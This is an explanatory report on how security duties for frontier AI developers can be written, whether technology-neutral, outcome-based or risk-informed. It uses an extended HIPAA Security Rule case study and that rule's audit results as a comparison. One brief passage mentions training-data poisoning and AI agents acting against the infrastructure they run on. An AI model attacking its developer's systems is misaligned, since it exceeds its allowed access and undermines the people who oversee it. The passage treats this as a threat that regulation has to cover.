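# Technology-neutral and technology-specific security standards for frontier AI

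## What it means for a security rule to be technology-neutral

A technology-neutral security rule states a duty or a result without naming the product, technique or control that an organisation must use to meet it, whereas a technology-specific rule names the control. European lawmakers have treated technology neutrality as a principle of telecommunications law since the late 1990s. The distinction has become pressing for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments in Europe and the United States now place security duties on the developers of frontier AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. Much of the concern is about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

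A legislature that wants developers to guard their weights could write the duty in at least three ways:

- Encrypt the weights with a named method.
- Prevent theft of the weights by a given class of attacker.
- Take reasonable measures to protect the weights, given your size and risk.

We will call these the encryption draft, the attacker draft and the reasonable-measures draft. They share a purpose but impose different requirements on a developer, and an inspector would need different evidence to check compliance with each.

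### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed standards

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), published by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, provides useful terms for these differences. It compares seven US security regimes, in fields from nuclear power to payment cards, and draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

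The encryption draft is what Mitch and colleagues call a prescriptive standard, one that specifies how an organisation must carry out a security measure. The US programme for contractors who handle classified information works this way, with detailed procedures that every participant follows. Mitch and colleagues say that prescriptive standards promote consistency, make enforcement clearer and are easier to adopt. One security manager told them that the classified-information rules were easier to follow because they left so little to interpretation. Other interviewees found such standards too rigid for the variety of real sites, and a familiar complaint is that companies meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure. For example, a developer could encrypt every stored copy of a model's weights exactly as the rule demands and still expose them whenever the model runs, since chips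 ordinarily compute on decrypted numbers.

Technology neutrality is a matter of degree. The rule "use encryption" specifies a technique but leaves nearly everything else to the developer. A rule that also specifies the algorithm, the key length and where the keys are stored is far more prescriptive and will probably go out of date sooner.

The attacker draft is an outcome-based standard, which means it defines what a developer must achieve and lets the developer choose how. RAND's security levels for AI developers are also outcome-based, since each level describes the strength of attacker a developer can withstand. Mitch and colleagues show the advantage of this approach with the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would enclose an open campus, when controlling access to the one building might work better. Outcome-based standards let organisations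 pick the most cost-effective measure and switch to a new one when threats change.

A technology-neutral rule creates more work for everyone. The organisation has to assess its own weaknesses and write a plan, and somebody competent has to review it. Reviewers may disagree about how much security is enough, but without review, an organisation can use its freedom to underinvest. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes a particular difficulty for small firms, which is that a company given a performance target may have to guess which technology will reach it, whereas a company told to install a certain component knows what to do. Some neutral regulations therefore list examples of technologies that comply. An appendix of that kind takes the drafter little effort, although a nervous company may well treat the examples as requirements.

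Risk-informed standards base their requirements on the threats and possible harm that a particular organisation faces. The reasonable-measures draft is mostly of this kind. An organisation under such a standard must keep assessing its risks and adjust its controls as they change, which takes a fairly mature security team. The draft also refers to a company's size, which affects what it can afford but may have little to do with how motivated attackers are to steal from it.

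Hybrid standards mix these types, and Mitch and colleagues found them common. A regime may use risk to determine which organisations it covers, then set outcomes they must achieve. It may also specify access controls in detail but let organisations choose how to protect against insiders, because their workforces differ.

Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on the security performance of regulated organisations to draw firm conclusions about which type protects best. The strengths and weaknesses they attribute to each type are therefore judgements from case studies and interviews. They do not rank the types, and hold that the choice depends on the industry and the control in question.

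### Four questions that often run together

People who argue over whether a rule is "neutral" are often arguing about different features of it. It helps to ask separately whether the rule names a specific control, whether it applies only to AI, what its requirements scale with, and who judges whether an organisation has done enough.

The EU's AI Act shows why a rule's scope should be considered separately from the controls it requires. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. This duty is AI-specific in scope, since it does not apply to a hospital or bank that trains no such model, but it is neutral about means, since the Act names no control. During negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected that special duties for general-purpose models would breach the Act's technology neutrality, because they thought it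 should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Their objection concerned scope and had no bearing on developers' freedom to choose their own defences. A law can also be general in scope and specific about means, for example if it orders every business in a country to encrypt customer records with one named algorithm.

A rule's scope can also be more or less tied to a technology. Mitch and colleagues define frontier developers by comparison, as those whose systems match or exceed the most advanced models of the day and pose elevated risks if somebody steals, misuses or compromises them, so the definition's reach changes as the field advances. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and so falls under stricter duties, when its training compute exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations. This fixed threshold is much easier to apply than a comparison, but the level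 of capability it corresponds to rises as developers learn to get more out of the same computation.

Scaling, also called proportionality, means adjusting a rule's requirements to an organisation's size, resources or risk. These factors can conflict. A laboratory of fifty people that trains a model as dangerous as any in the world would have a light duty under a rule that scales by size, but the heaviest duty under one that scales by risk. The reasonable-measures draft joins size and risk with "and" without specifying which takes priority. A compromise may be tolerable in health care, where the US privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) covers both small practices and large hospital groups. It is harder to defend for an asset whose theft could harm people far outside the company. RAND's own proposed regime for high-risk developers would sort them into tiers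 by training compute, which at least makes the scale explicit.

The most common omission in the wording of a duty is who judges compliance, and all three drafts leave it out. The judge could be the company itself, a regulator, a private auditor or a court after something has gone wrong, and the same wording will have different effects in each case. An audit is an examination by someone other than the people responsible for the controls, against stated criteria and with evidence. Self-attestation is the organisation's own signed statement that it complies. The US Department of Defense at first let its contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found missing multifactor authentication, weak management of known vulnerabilities and poor protection of sensitive unclassified information. The department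 had already mandated those controls, so vague drafting cannot explain the failures. Precise wording makes a breach easier to recognise, but someone still has to check for one. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

A technology-neutral rule leaves more to whoever judges compliance, so the choice of who judges matters more. The doctoral thesis *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* builds a general account of technology neutrality on this point. It treats neutrality as a form of delegation, in which the legislature leaves someone else to work out how the technical details matter, and uses that account to map gaps in competence and legitimacy in EU law on AI. For security, the competence gap is the more obvious concern, because a regulator without engineers who understand how a developer serves its models can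 hardly decide whether the developer's measures were reasonable.

### The legal arguments for and against neutrality

Lawyers have been arguing about neutrality in information technology for two decades, and much of the early work tried to establish what the term meant. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that its advocates used the term in several different senses, and asked whether it achieved what legislators wanted. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, had already described neutrality as a trade-off, arguing that legislation should be general enough about technology to last but specific enough to give people adequate legal certainty. The right balance depends on the goal of the regulation, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is to interpret the text.

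Two of those criteria apply strongly to frontier AI security, and they conflict. The technology is very turbulent, which favours abstract rules, but developers and their inspectors also need to know soon what counts as compliance, which favours detailed ones. Koops suggests ways to have some of both: a general statute with more concrete rules at lower levels, open-ended wording, and a mixture of abstract and concrete provisions that the authorities evaluate periodically. The AI Act uses several such devices, including codes of practice and powers to amend details without a new statute. In *Implications of Regulating a Moving Target*, Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2025) weigh these devices against the value of predictable law, the same trade-off Koops described.

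One argument against naming technologies in rules is that some past attempts worked badly. Some rules on intercepting email relied on inspecting the packets of one mail protocol, and *On technology neutral policies for e-identity* notes that they ran into trouble where people mostly read their mail in a web browser. The EU's directive on electronic signatures built its concept of an advanced signature on a particular kind of certificate and signing device. SCL's *How To Make Bad Law* cites it as an example of lawmakers writing detailed technical provisions for the uncertainties of the moment when they could have specified the social and commercial outcome they wanted. Security rules face a further problem because attackers study a named control and look for ways around it.

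Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), criticized neutrality as suboptimal and often self-defeating, using US copyright law as the case study. The copyright statute covers works in any medium, including media invented after Congress passed it, yet Congress has revised it many times and it still treats equivalent technologies inconsistently. Greenberg traces this to four problems, which Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, labels prediction, penumbra, perspective and pretense. Congress cannot predict what it will cost to apply an old duty to a new technology. A broad law leaves a wide penumbra of cases where nobody knows whether it applies, and legislators who believe their statute is future-proof are slow to clarify them. Outcomes also vary with the judge's perspective. Courts found different grounds for liability in Napster,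 Aimster and Grokster, for example, though all three services let people download music without paying. Equal treatment can be a pretense, because a law that extends old duties to new businesses tends to protect the incumbents.

Greenberg proposes a mixed approach called technological discrimination, in which lawmakers write rules for known categories of technology, and courts and agencies decide whether a new technology is equivalent to a known one. Linford agrees with most of Greenberg's account of the problems but doubts this solution. Linford argues that each narrow category would have its own unclear edges, creating many penumbras instead of one. Legislators or administrators would face the problem of perspective instead of judges, and would find it just as hard. Linford answers the charge of pretense by saying that Congress chose to apply the same law to old and new technologies and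 was entitled to do so.

How much of this carries over to security depends on the kind of neutrality. Greenberg argues against neutrality of scope, where a law covers every technology, present and future. The reasonable-measures draft is neutral about means but covers only one kind of file. The worry about unpredicted costs is therefore weaker, since a developer that may choose its own defences can look for cheaper ones. The problems of penumbra and perspective carry over rather well. The penumbra problem arises because it is unclear whether "the weights" include a compressed copy of a model, or a smaller model trained to imitate the original. The perspective problem arises because one assessor may judge the design of a developer's defences while another judges the result of a simulated break-in, and they could reach opposite verdicts on the same company.

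Paul Ohm gave a more political reason for specificity in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A law tied to particular technologies goes out of date, so the legislature has to debate it again, whereas a neutral surveillance law extends the government's powers to each new technology without that debate. The argument assumes that legislators will return to the law, and their record is not encouraging. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law*, Congress expected the communications privacy statute it passed in 1986 to last a decade or perhaps two, but four decades later it sorely needs an update. A March 2026 proposal in Lawfare, which aims partly for a more technology-neutral framework, would extend to electronic communications several protections that the law already gives to speech and telephone calls. When a security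 rule goes out of date, companies keep spending money on a control that attackers may already know how to beat until the legislature updates the rule.

### Writing the law before or after the event

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by Louis Kaplow, gives the economist's version of the debate and uses both words in a special sense. A "rule" is a precise command whose content the lawmaker settles before anyone acts. A "standard" is an open norm, such as reasonable care, whose content a court or agency settles afterwards. What RAND calls a prescriptive standard is therefore a "rule" in Kaplow's terms.

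Precise commands cost more to write than open norms because the lawmaker has to investigate in advance, but they cost less to use because an open norm leaves everyone subject to it to predict what it will mean and every adjudicator to work it out. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends largely on how often people will apply the law. Let W be the extra cost of writing the precise version, n the number of times somebody applies the law, and d the saving each time from having a precise text. The precise version is cheaper overall when n × d is greater than W. For illustration, if W is $5 million and d is $50,000, the precise version pays for itself after 100 applications.

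There are few frontier developers, and on this count alone an open norm looks right for them. By the same reasoning, precise commands would suit US health care, where Mitch and colleagues put the number of covered organisations above one million. HIPAA nevertheless relies largely on open norms, likely because those organisations vary so much. A command precise enough for a large hospital would be absurd for a solo practitioner, and a large number of cases favours precise commands only when the cases are similar. Payment card security, where merchants and banks handle much the same data, has detailed requirements.

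In Kaplow's comparison, an open norm gets its content when someone judges conduct after the fact. This is a particular problem for model weights, because nobody can recall a copied file, so a judgement made after a theft comes too late. A regulator can keep the open wording and avoid this problem by reviewing each developer's security plan before an incident. However, someone must then do the detailed thinking in advance for every company, which loses part of the effort that open wording saves.

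In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and co-authors recommend that policymakers start regulating AI with high-level principles, have regulators closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build regulatory capacity. They think the requirements should probably become more specific over time. They state that their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are young, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It follows that different requirements should become specific at different speeds. Multifactor authentication is established and well understood, so there is little reason to leave it to a principle. There is more reason to do so for protecting weights while a model runs, which is a less mature practice. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* is more sceptical that rules of any type can last, and recommends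 modular rules that regulators revise as conditions change.

The sequence in *From Principles to Rules* has a weak point in its early phase, when the principles are loosest and the regulator that must oversee them is least experienced. If the regulator never develops the capacity it needs, the country is left with open-ended principles that nobody can apply.

### What a developer protects and what an auditor needs

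Weights are the most portable of a developer's valuable assets, but a rule that covered only weights would leave much else exposed. Mitch and colleagues start with weights and add architectural design, training data and operational infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also lists code. Algorithms and other research secrets matter because a rival who learns them may be able to train a comparable model without stealing anything else. Training data needs protection from copying and from poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that change what the model learns.

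Poisoning attacks a model's integrity, which is the assurance that nobody has altered it or made it behave in ways its developer did not intend. None of the three drafts covers integrity. Changing the weights without copying them would not breach even the attacker draft, which forbids only theft. The attacker also need not be a person. Gekker and colleagues include cases in which an AI agent acts against the infrastructure it runs on, so a rule that defines a class of attacker has to specify whether that class includes the developer's own model.

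An auditor needs a criterion, evidence, access and a date to check any of these duties. The criterion defines what counts as a pass. Evidence might be configuration records, access logs or the results of a simulated attack. Access means reaching the systems and staff that can supply the evidence, which a developer may resist because every visitor with access is another security risk. The encryption draft states its own criterion, and an auditor could check most of it from configuration records. The attacker draft's criterion is clear enough, but direct evidence is scarce because the absence of a known theft may mean only that nobody noticed one. Under the reasonable-measures draft, the auditor must first build a criterion from the company's own risk assessment, then decide whether that assessment was honest and competent.

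Methods for assessing and auditing AI companies are still immature. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts took part in the exercise behind *AI Security Priorities*, and protocols for this work came seventh among the needs they rated most important. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits to frontier laboratories, as the paper discloses. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of hardware to guard weights, code and data while a system is running, came fourth. The encryption draft does not cover protection at that stage.

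An audit finding describes a system as it stood when the auditor looked, so its date matters. If a developer passes an audit in March and moves its weights to a different cluster in April, the March report contains no evidence about the new machines. Automated monitoring can shorten the interval between checks for things that software can measure, such as unpatched programs or a changed access setting. It helps much less in judging whether the measures as a whole were reasonable.

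## The HIPAA Security Rule: how a scaled rule without named technologies works

The HIPAA Security Rule is the US law closest to the reasonable-measures draft. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2003, and most of the organisations it covers have had to comply since April 2005. Covered organisations must protect electronic patient data with measures that suit their size and risks, and they choose the technology themselves. As of August 2026, the rule was still in effect and HHS's proposal to modify it, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), was pending.

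HHS had to write one rule that both a two-doctor clinic and a national insurer could use to work out what was reasonable for them. It added a list of fairly concrete measures to the open-ended duty and let organisations depart from many of them if they wrote down why.

### Whom the rule covers and what it protects

The rule applies to health plans, clearinghouses (companies that convert billing data between formats) and health care providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. The statute calls these covered entities. The rule doesn't apply to patients, or to researchers who neither work for a covered entity nor are one.

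The rule also applies to business associates, which are companies that handle patient data on a covered entity's behalf. In 2003 it reached them only through their contracts with covered entities, but the HITECH Act of 2009 made them directly liable. They now vary widely, and HHS's examples range from a medical transcriptionist to a large cloud service provider.

These organisations must protect identifiable health information in electronic form, whether they are storing it or sending it. They must preserve its confidentiality, its integrity (nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority) and its availability to the people entitled to use it. Integrity matters in medicine because a changed allergy record can hurt a patient even if no outsider sees it.

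The restriction to electronic data produced some odd boundaries, including one between types of fax. According to the preamble to the final rule, published in HHS's *Health Insurance Reform* (2003), a paper-to-paper fax is outside the rule because the information was not electronic before it was sent. A computer system that faxes a stored record to a caller is covered, and HHS thought that excluding it would open "a huge loophole". So the rule is technology-neutral about defences but depends on the form of the data, and it has the unclear edges that Greenberg predicted for broad laws.

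### Duty, standards and specifications

The rule has three layers. The first is a general duty, set out in section 164.306(a) of *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the text. An organisation must ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the electronic health information it holds or sends. It must also protect that information against reasonably anticipated threats, improper uses and improper disclosures, and make sure its workforce complies.

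One commenter on the word "ensure" pointed out to HHS that no system is free of risk. HHS agreed, and thought Congress had used the word to set an exceptionally high goal while accepting that some trade-offs were necessary, so an organisation must do its best to balance the risks against the cost of protection.

Below the general duty, the rule sets 18 standards that every organisation must meet. Nine are administrative, four physical and five technical. Many cover matters such as training, contracts and emergency planning, which a rule that listed only technologies would miss.

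The lowest layer consists of implementation specifications, which are more detailed instructions for meeting a standard. A required specification binds everyone. An addressable specification is a measure that an organisation must adopt if it is reasonable and appropriate there, or else document why not and use an alternative where one is needed. Five of the standards show how the layers fit together:

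| Standard | What the organisation must do | Required specifications | Addressable specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security management process | Prevent, detect, contain and correct violations | Risk analysis; risk management; sanctions for staff; review of system activity | None |
| Contingency plan | Prepare for emergencies that damage its systems | Data backup; disaster recovery; emergency operation | Testing and revision; ranking of critical systems |
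| Access control | Admit only authorised people and programs | Unique user identification; emergency access | Automatic logoff; encryption |
| Person or entity authentication | Verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be | None | None |
| Transmission security | Guard data sent over a network | None | Integrity controls; encryption |

Where a standard has no specifications, as with authentication, its own sentence is the whole instruction, and it is mandatory.

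The table also shows that the rule names some techniques. Encryption appears twice and automatic logoff once, both as addressable specifications. The required specifications are mostly plans, procedures and records, and even the most concrete, a unique name or number for each user, can be met with almost any software. The rule names no product, algorithm or key length.

### The four scaling factors

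Section 164.306(b)(2) lists what an organisation must take into account when it chooses its security measures:

- its size, complexity and capabilities;
- its technical infrastructure, hardware and software security capabilities;
- the costs of security measures;
- the probability and criticality of potential risks to the information.

Only the last factor concerns danger, while the other three concern what the organisation can do or afford. The regulation does not weight or rank the four, so it leaves open the same conflict between size and risk as the reasonable-measures draft. For example, it does not specify whether budget or risk prevails for a psychiatrist in solo practice who has a tiny budget but holds records that could ruin people's lives if exposed.

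HHS set some limits. Cost is one of several factors, and HHS wrote that it does not release anyone from the duty to have adequate security. When a commenter asked whether especially sensitive data should count for more, HHS replied that all of the data must receive at least the protection the standards require, and that organisations were free to do more.

The scaling came partly from Congress, which told HHS in the HIPAA statute to consider the cost of security measures and the needs of small and rural providers. Some commenters wanted definitions of "small" and "rural", but HHS saw no need for them because each organisation would fit its response to its own needs and capabilities. As a result, the Security Rule has no size thresholds or tiers for its safeguards. This avoids the large jump in duties that slightly more training compute can trigger under a fixed threshold like the AI Act's.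 But an outsider cannot tell how much the rule requires of a given clinic without reading the clinic's own analysis.

The preamble gives several examples of scaling. One organisation may only need to lock its backup diskettes away and control who has the key, while another may need a secure computer facility at a different site. A company with hundreds of employees in several places may decide it needs a formal policy on who can see which records, while a small provider could manage with a short desktop procedure.

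### Why the 2003 rule took this form

HHS published the first version of the rule in August 1998 and received about 2,350 comments. Many commenters objected to the 69 mandatory "implementation features" as burdensome and intrusive. Some wanted the features made optional, and others wanted them removed. Numerous commenters also warned that technology was changing so fast that specific requirements could become obsolete and might even hold back progress.

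HHS accepted much of this. It rewrote the standards in terms "as generic as possible", kept 13 specifications as required, and created the addressable category for most of the rest. It chose the 13 based on accepted industry practice, advice from federal security experts, and a 1997 National Research Council report on protecting electronic health records.

However, the department refused to delete the specifications altogether. It argued that without them the standards would be "too general to understand, apply effectively, and enforce consistently", and that some of the measures were so basic that nobody could protect health data without them. Risk analysis is one example, because an organisation that has not assessed its own risks has no basis for deciding which other measures are reasonable.

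The 1998 version of the authentication standard required unique user identification, automatic logoff and at least one of the following: biometrics, a password, a personal identification number, telephone callback or a physical token. Telephone callback, in which a computer rings the user back on a known number, made sense for dial-up connections but would be out of place in a current regulation. HHS dropped the list as too specific and kept a general duty to verify identity. It has not had to amend that duty to accommodate later login methods. However, the duty also does not require anyone to move beyond passwords unless their own risk analysis leads them to.

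The encryption requirement changed in a similar way. HHS first proposed requiring organisations to encrypt data sent over open networks such as the internet or dial-up lines. Commenters objected that dial-up calls were very rarely intercepted and that encryption was expensive and slow. HHS also accepted that small and rural providers did not yet have a simple way to exchange encrypted email with patients, so it made encryption addressable. Other commenters asked for a minimum algorithm strength, but HHS declined because it expected faster code-breaking to soon make any minimum out of date.

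The comments also showed that a number of readers had taken the 1998 text's examples of acceptable measures to be the only acceptable ones. HHS explained that the examples were illustrations, and it made several provisions more general to prevent the same mistake.

A minority of commenters objected to the whole approach. Some said that HHS had let the organisations it regulated set the real standards, to the detriment of patients' privacy. Others expected procedural burdens with no real gain in security. HHS answered that organisations could not make their own rules, "only their own technology choices". This reply seems too simple, because an organisation that decides a measure is unreasonable for it, and that no substitute is needed, has decided how much risk to accept, which is more than a choice of technology. The critics were right that the rule delegates some of the substance, although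 the 13 required specifications limit how much.

HHS gave two reasons for not naming technologies in the rule. The technology was changing quickly, and the regulated organisations were too varied for any single set of solutions to suit them all. Only the first reason applies easily to frontier AI, because the few companies that train the most capable models differ from one another much less than a rural clinic does from a multi-state insurer.

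### How an organisation decides on an addressable measure

The word "addressable" sounds like "optional", and HHS still has to tell people that it is not. The procedure in section 164.306(d)(3), read together with the 2003 preamble, goes as follows:

1. The organisation analyses the risks to its electronic health information. This is a required specification, so nobody can skip it.
2. It assesses whether the addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its environment, considering how much the measure would probably contribute to protecting the information.
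3. If the measure is reasonable and appropriate, the organisation must implement it.
4. If it is not, the organisation must document why, and must implement an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable and appropriate.
5. If the organisation can meet the standard with neither the measure nor an alternative, it may do without both. It must then document that decision, its reasons and how it is meeting the standard.

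In every case it must meet the standard itself. The flexibility applies only to the route.

HHS advises that the written record include the factors the organisation considered and the results of the risk assessment behind the decision. The organisation must keep such records for six years after it created them or they were last in effect, whichever is later. It must also review its documentation periodically and update it when changes in its operations or environment affect security. The rule does not require HHS to approve any of this in advance, so a clinic can keep its reasons on file and show them only if an investigator or auditor asks.

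The preamble's best-known example of an alternative concerns the addressable measure for integrity, an electronic mechanism to confirm that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the data. HHS thought that making electronic copies for this purpose might well be unreasonable for a small provider's office, and that paper copies might be more practical and give enough protection. A doctor who doubts an electronic entry could compare it with the printout.

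The example shows how loosely one can read "equivalent". A printout helps only when somebody already suspects a problem and goes to look, whereas software can check every record every night. Both serve the same purpose, but the printout is a much weaker check, and HHS evidently accepted that for a small office. The office would still need backups, because a separate specification requires everyone covered by the rule to keep retrievable exact copies of their electronic data.

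HHS illustrated the fifth step with a small practice in which everyone shares responsibility for all the patient records. Detailed procedures for granting and changing access rights would achieve nothing there, since everyone has the same rights. The practice can record that reason and does not need to adopt a substitute.

### Encryption at rest in a clinic and in a hospital group

Encryption at rest means encrypting data in storage, for example on a laptop's disk. The specification reads: "Implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt electronic protected health information." It is an addressable measure under the access control standard. HHS explains in *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?* that encryption is not mandatory, but that an organisation must encrypt if its risk assessment shows this to be reasonable and appropriate.

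Suppose that in 2005 two doctors keep their records on one server in a back room. They have no laptops and no technical staff. Their records program will not run on an encrypted disk, and replacing it would cost more than they spend on computers in several years. Their risk analysis identifies burglary as the main threat to the stored data. Going through the four factors, they find that:

- they are small, with little technical capability;
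- their existing software cannot support encryption;
- the cost is high for them;
- a burglary is unlikely, though it would expose every patient they have.

They conclude that encryption is not reasonable and appropriate for now. They write down these reasons and instead choose to bolt the server down in a locked and alarmed room, give each person a separate password and forbid copying records to portable devices. They then have to satisfy themselves that these steps meet the access control standard. An assessor might or might not accept this, since the lock would delay a burglar but the passwords would do little to protect the records on a stolen disk.

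By 2026, common operating systems include disk encryption at no extra charge, current records programs work with it, and one of the doctors at the same practice takes a laptop home. The cost of encryption has almost disappeared, and the risk of loss has gone up. Section 164.306(e) requires organisations to review their measures and modify them as needed, so the doctors cannot rely on the 2005 memo and must encrypt. The specification now requires encryption of a practice that it previously exempted, although its wording has not changed. This is the main attraction of a technology-neutral rule, but it depends on somebody at the practice reviewing the old memo.

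The hospital group has six hospitals, thousands of laptops, a data centre and a security team. Its size and capabilities favour encryption. The total cost is high, but small relative to its budget. With so many portable devices, the group can expect to lose some every year. It could hardly argue that encrypting laptops, servers and backups is unreasonable.

The group's difficulty is with older equipment, such as scanners that store images and run software the hospital cannot modify. A commenter on the 1998 proposal warned HHS that older imaging devices would probably need their software retrofitted or replaced. It is sensible to make the assessment separately for each type of system. For the scanners, the group records that encryption is not possible without replacing them, puts them on an isolated part of the network, restricts who can enter the room, moves images promptly to encrypted storage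 and sets a date for replacement.

By 2026 the clinic and the hospital group have reached much the same answer on laptops. The rule's scaling mainly affects the exceptions and how much analysis each should be able to produce. The wording also leaves a gap for both, because it refers to "a mechanism" without specifying how many devices the mechanism must cover. That gap helped the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center overturn a penalty in court.

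### What an auditor can check

An organisation that declines to follow an addressable specification still produces evidence. An auditor of the hospital group can ask for the risk analysis, the written reason for leaving the scanners unencrypted and proof that the isolated network exists. Each can fail a fairly objective test. The risk analysis may omit a data centre, the written reason may be dated after the auditor's letter arrived, or the scanners may be on the main network. A bare duty to take reasonable measures would give the auditor none of these starting points.

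Judging whether the choice was good enough is harder. Under HHS's audit protocol, auditors assess whether an alternative gives protection equivalent to the original measure, but the protocol provides no scale for the comparison. One auditor might compare the isolated network with encryption by how well each protects against hackers, and another by how well each protects the data if equipment is stolen.

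In the original consultation, a commenter asked how anyone could certify compliance when the rule did not specify a permissible level of risk. HHS replied that section 164.306(a) specifies it. That section contains the general duty, which refers to "reasonably anticipated" threats. The risk management specification requires an organisation to reduce its risks to a "reasonable and appropriate level" to comply with that duty. This reasoning is close to circular, and someone still has to decide what is reasonable.

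In most cases that person works for the organisation. The 1998 proposal would have required certification, either in-house or by an outside body. The final rule replaced this with a periodic evaluation. An organisation may use its own workforce for it, partly because HHS thought an external evaluation might cost small providers too much. An evaluation by the people responsible for the controls is not an audit. HHS also declined to write certification criteria, saying that it lacked the resources to cover so many different business environments, the same variety that had justified the flexible rule. It expected the market to develop methods of evaluation instead, which left assessors without a common standard.

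The rule also sets no fixed interval for evaluations. After the first one, an organisation must evaluate again when changes in its operations or surroundings affect security. HHS rejected a request to require documentation reviews at least once a year, because the need would vary between organisations. Tying evaluations to change suits a clinic that replaces its records system once a decade, but a company that alters its systems every week would have to evaluate almost constantly unless somebody first decided which changes were large enough to count.

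## HIPAA in audits, in court and in the proposal to tighten it

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the Security Rule, and the HITECH Act of 2009 requires HHS to audit compliance periodically. The Office began with a pilot programme of site visits to covered entities. In 2016 and 2017 it switched to desk audits, in which auditors review documents that organisations upload. Its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) shows poor results for the 166 covered entities and 41 business associates audited. About one in seven of the covered entities tested on the Security Rule had an adequate risk analysis, on which most other decisions under the rule depend.

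### What the auditors found

The Office sorted covered entities into categories and drew at random from each, so that the sample would include organisations of different types, sizes and locations. Of the 166 covered entities it chose, 150 were health care providers. It drew the business associates at random from lists that the covered entities supplied. Each organisation had ten business days to send its documents.

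Auditors rated compliance with each requirement they examined from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). A 2 meant that the organisation substantially met the criteria, a 3 meant minimal efforts, and a 4 meant negligible efforts, such as policies copied straight from an association's template.

The Security Rule part of the audit covered two required specifications, risk analysis and risk management. Auditors put these to 63 covered entities and to all the business associates. They checked the other 103 covered entities against HIPAA's separate rules on privacy and breach notification, which contain some much more precise duties. The ratings for covered entities therefore allow a rough comparison between precise and open-ended requirements:

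| Requirement | Covered entities audited | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice prominently on the website | 103 | 75 | 25 |
| Tell patients about a breach on time | 103 | 73 | 23 |
| Include the required statements in the privacy notice | 103 | 36 | 67 |
| Include the required content in breach letters | 103 | 29 | 69 |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11 | 92 |
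| Analyse security risks | 63 | 9 | 54 |
| Manage security risks | 63 | 4 | 59 |

Some rows add up to less than the total because the requirement did not apply to a few organisations. Business associates did slightly better on security, with 7 of 41 rated 1 or 2 for risk analysis and 5 of 41 for risk management.

Precise wording seems to have helped most where the duty was a single visible act. The two best results in the table are for a deadline and a web page, and the worst is for the open-ended duty to manage security risks. But organisations also did badly on some precise rules. The rules specify the contents of a privacy notice in detail, and HHS publishes a model notice that a provider can fill in, yet only two of the 103 organisations complied fully. The right of access has a 30-day deadline, but nearly 90% of organisations failed to show that they were applying it correctly, a slightly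 worse result than for risk analysis.

The security failures were mostly basic. When asked for a risk analysis, some organisations sent a description of a patient's prescription coverage, a paper on pharmacy fraud or a conflict-of-interest form signed by staff. Others sent a template manual that nobody had adapted, or evidence of work by a security contractor with no analysis behind it. A better definition of "reasonable and appropriate" would have made little difference to these organisations. Misunderstanding played some part, though. Of the 56 organisations that responded to draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misread the law or the request for documents.

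One small provider's risk analysis was inadequate in 2010, much better in 2013 and comprehensive by 2015, showing that a small organisation can meet the duty. Another organisation had an appropriate risk management plan in 2013 but never updated it. Some planned to use encryption but failed to implement it, or took unreasonably long to do so. Lapses like these matter most under a technology-neutral rule, which relies on organisations to update their own decisions.

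The audits tested no addressable specification, so they give no direct evidence on whether organisations abuse the freedom to decline a measure such as encryption. The indirect evidence is bad, because few organisations had the risk analysis that such a decision requires. Desk audits also measure paperwork, so a hospital with poor records would have scored badly however strong its defences were, and excellent records could have led to a good score even if the servers were unpatched.

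### How little the programme could check

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found the audit programme too narrow to assess how well organisations protected patient data. The Office for Civil Rights' published audit protocol has 180 elements, but the 2016 and 2017 audits used only eight. Two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and both were administrative. The audits examined no physical or technical safeguards, so they most likely missed hospitals that lacked basic protection against common attacks.

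The Office identified serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only three compliance reviews, just one of which concerned the Security Rule. It did not require any organisation to correct its deficiencies or confirm that it had done so.

The Inspector General recommended that the Office make sure organisations fix such deficiencies promptly. The Office refused. It said it had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance, and that organisations might decline to take part if a finding could lead to a penalty. It also argued that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective plan, and that the Office had no power to seek a court order. The Inspector General replied that an organisation that pays a penalty must still comply. In July 2026 the Inspector General closed this recommendation as unimplemented and the other three as implemented,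 including one to extend the audits to physical and technical safeguards.

Both sides had a point about making the audits voluntary. Organisations probably cooperate more readily when an audit has no consequences, but such an audit gives patients little assurance. Voluntary participation may also make compliance look better than it is, if the organisations with the most to hide were the most likely to decline.

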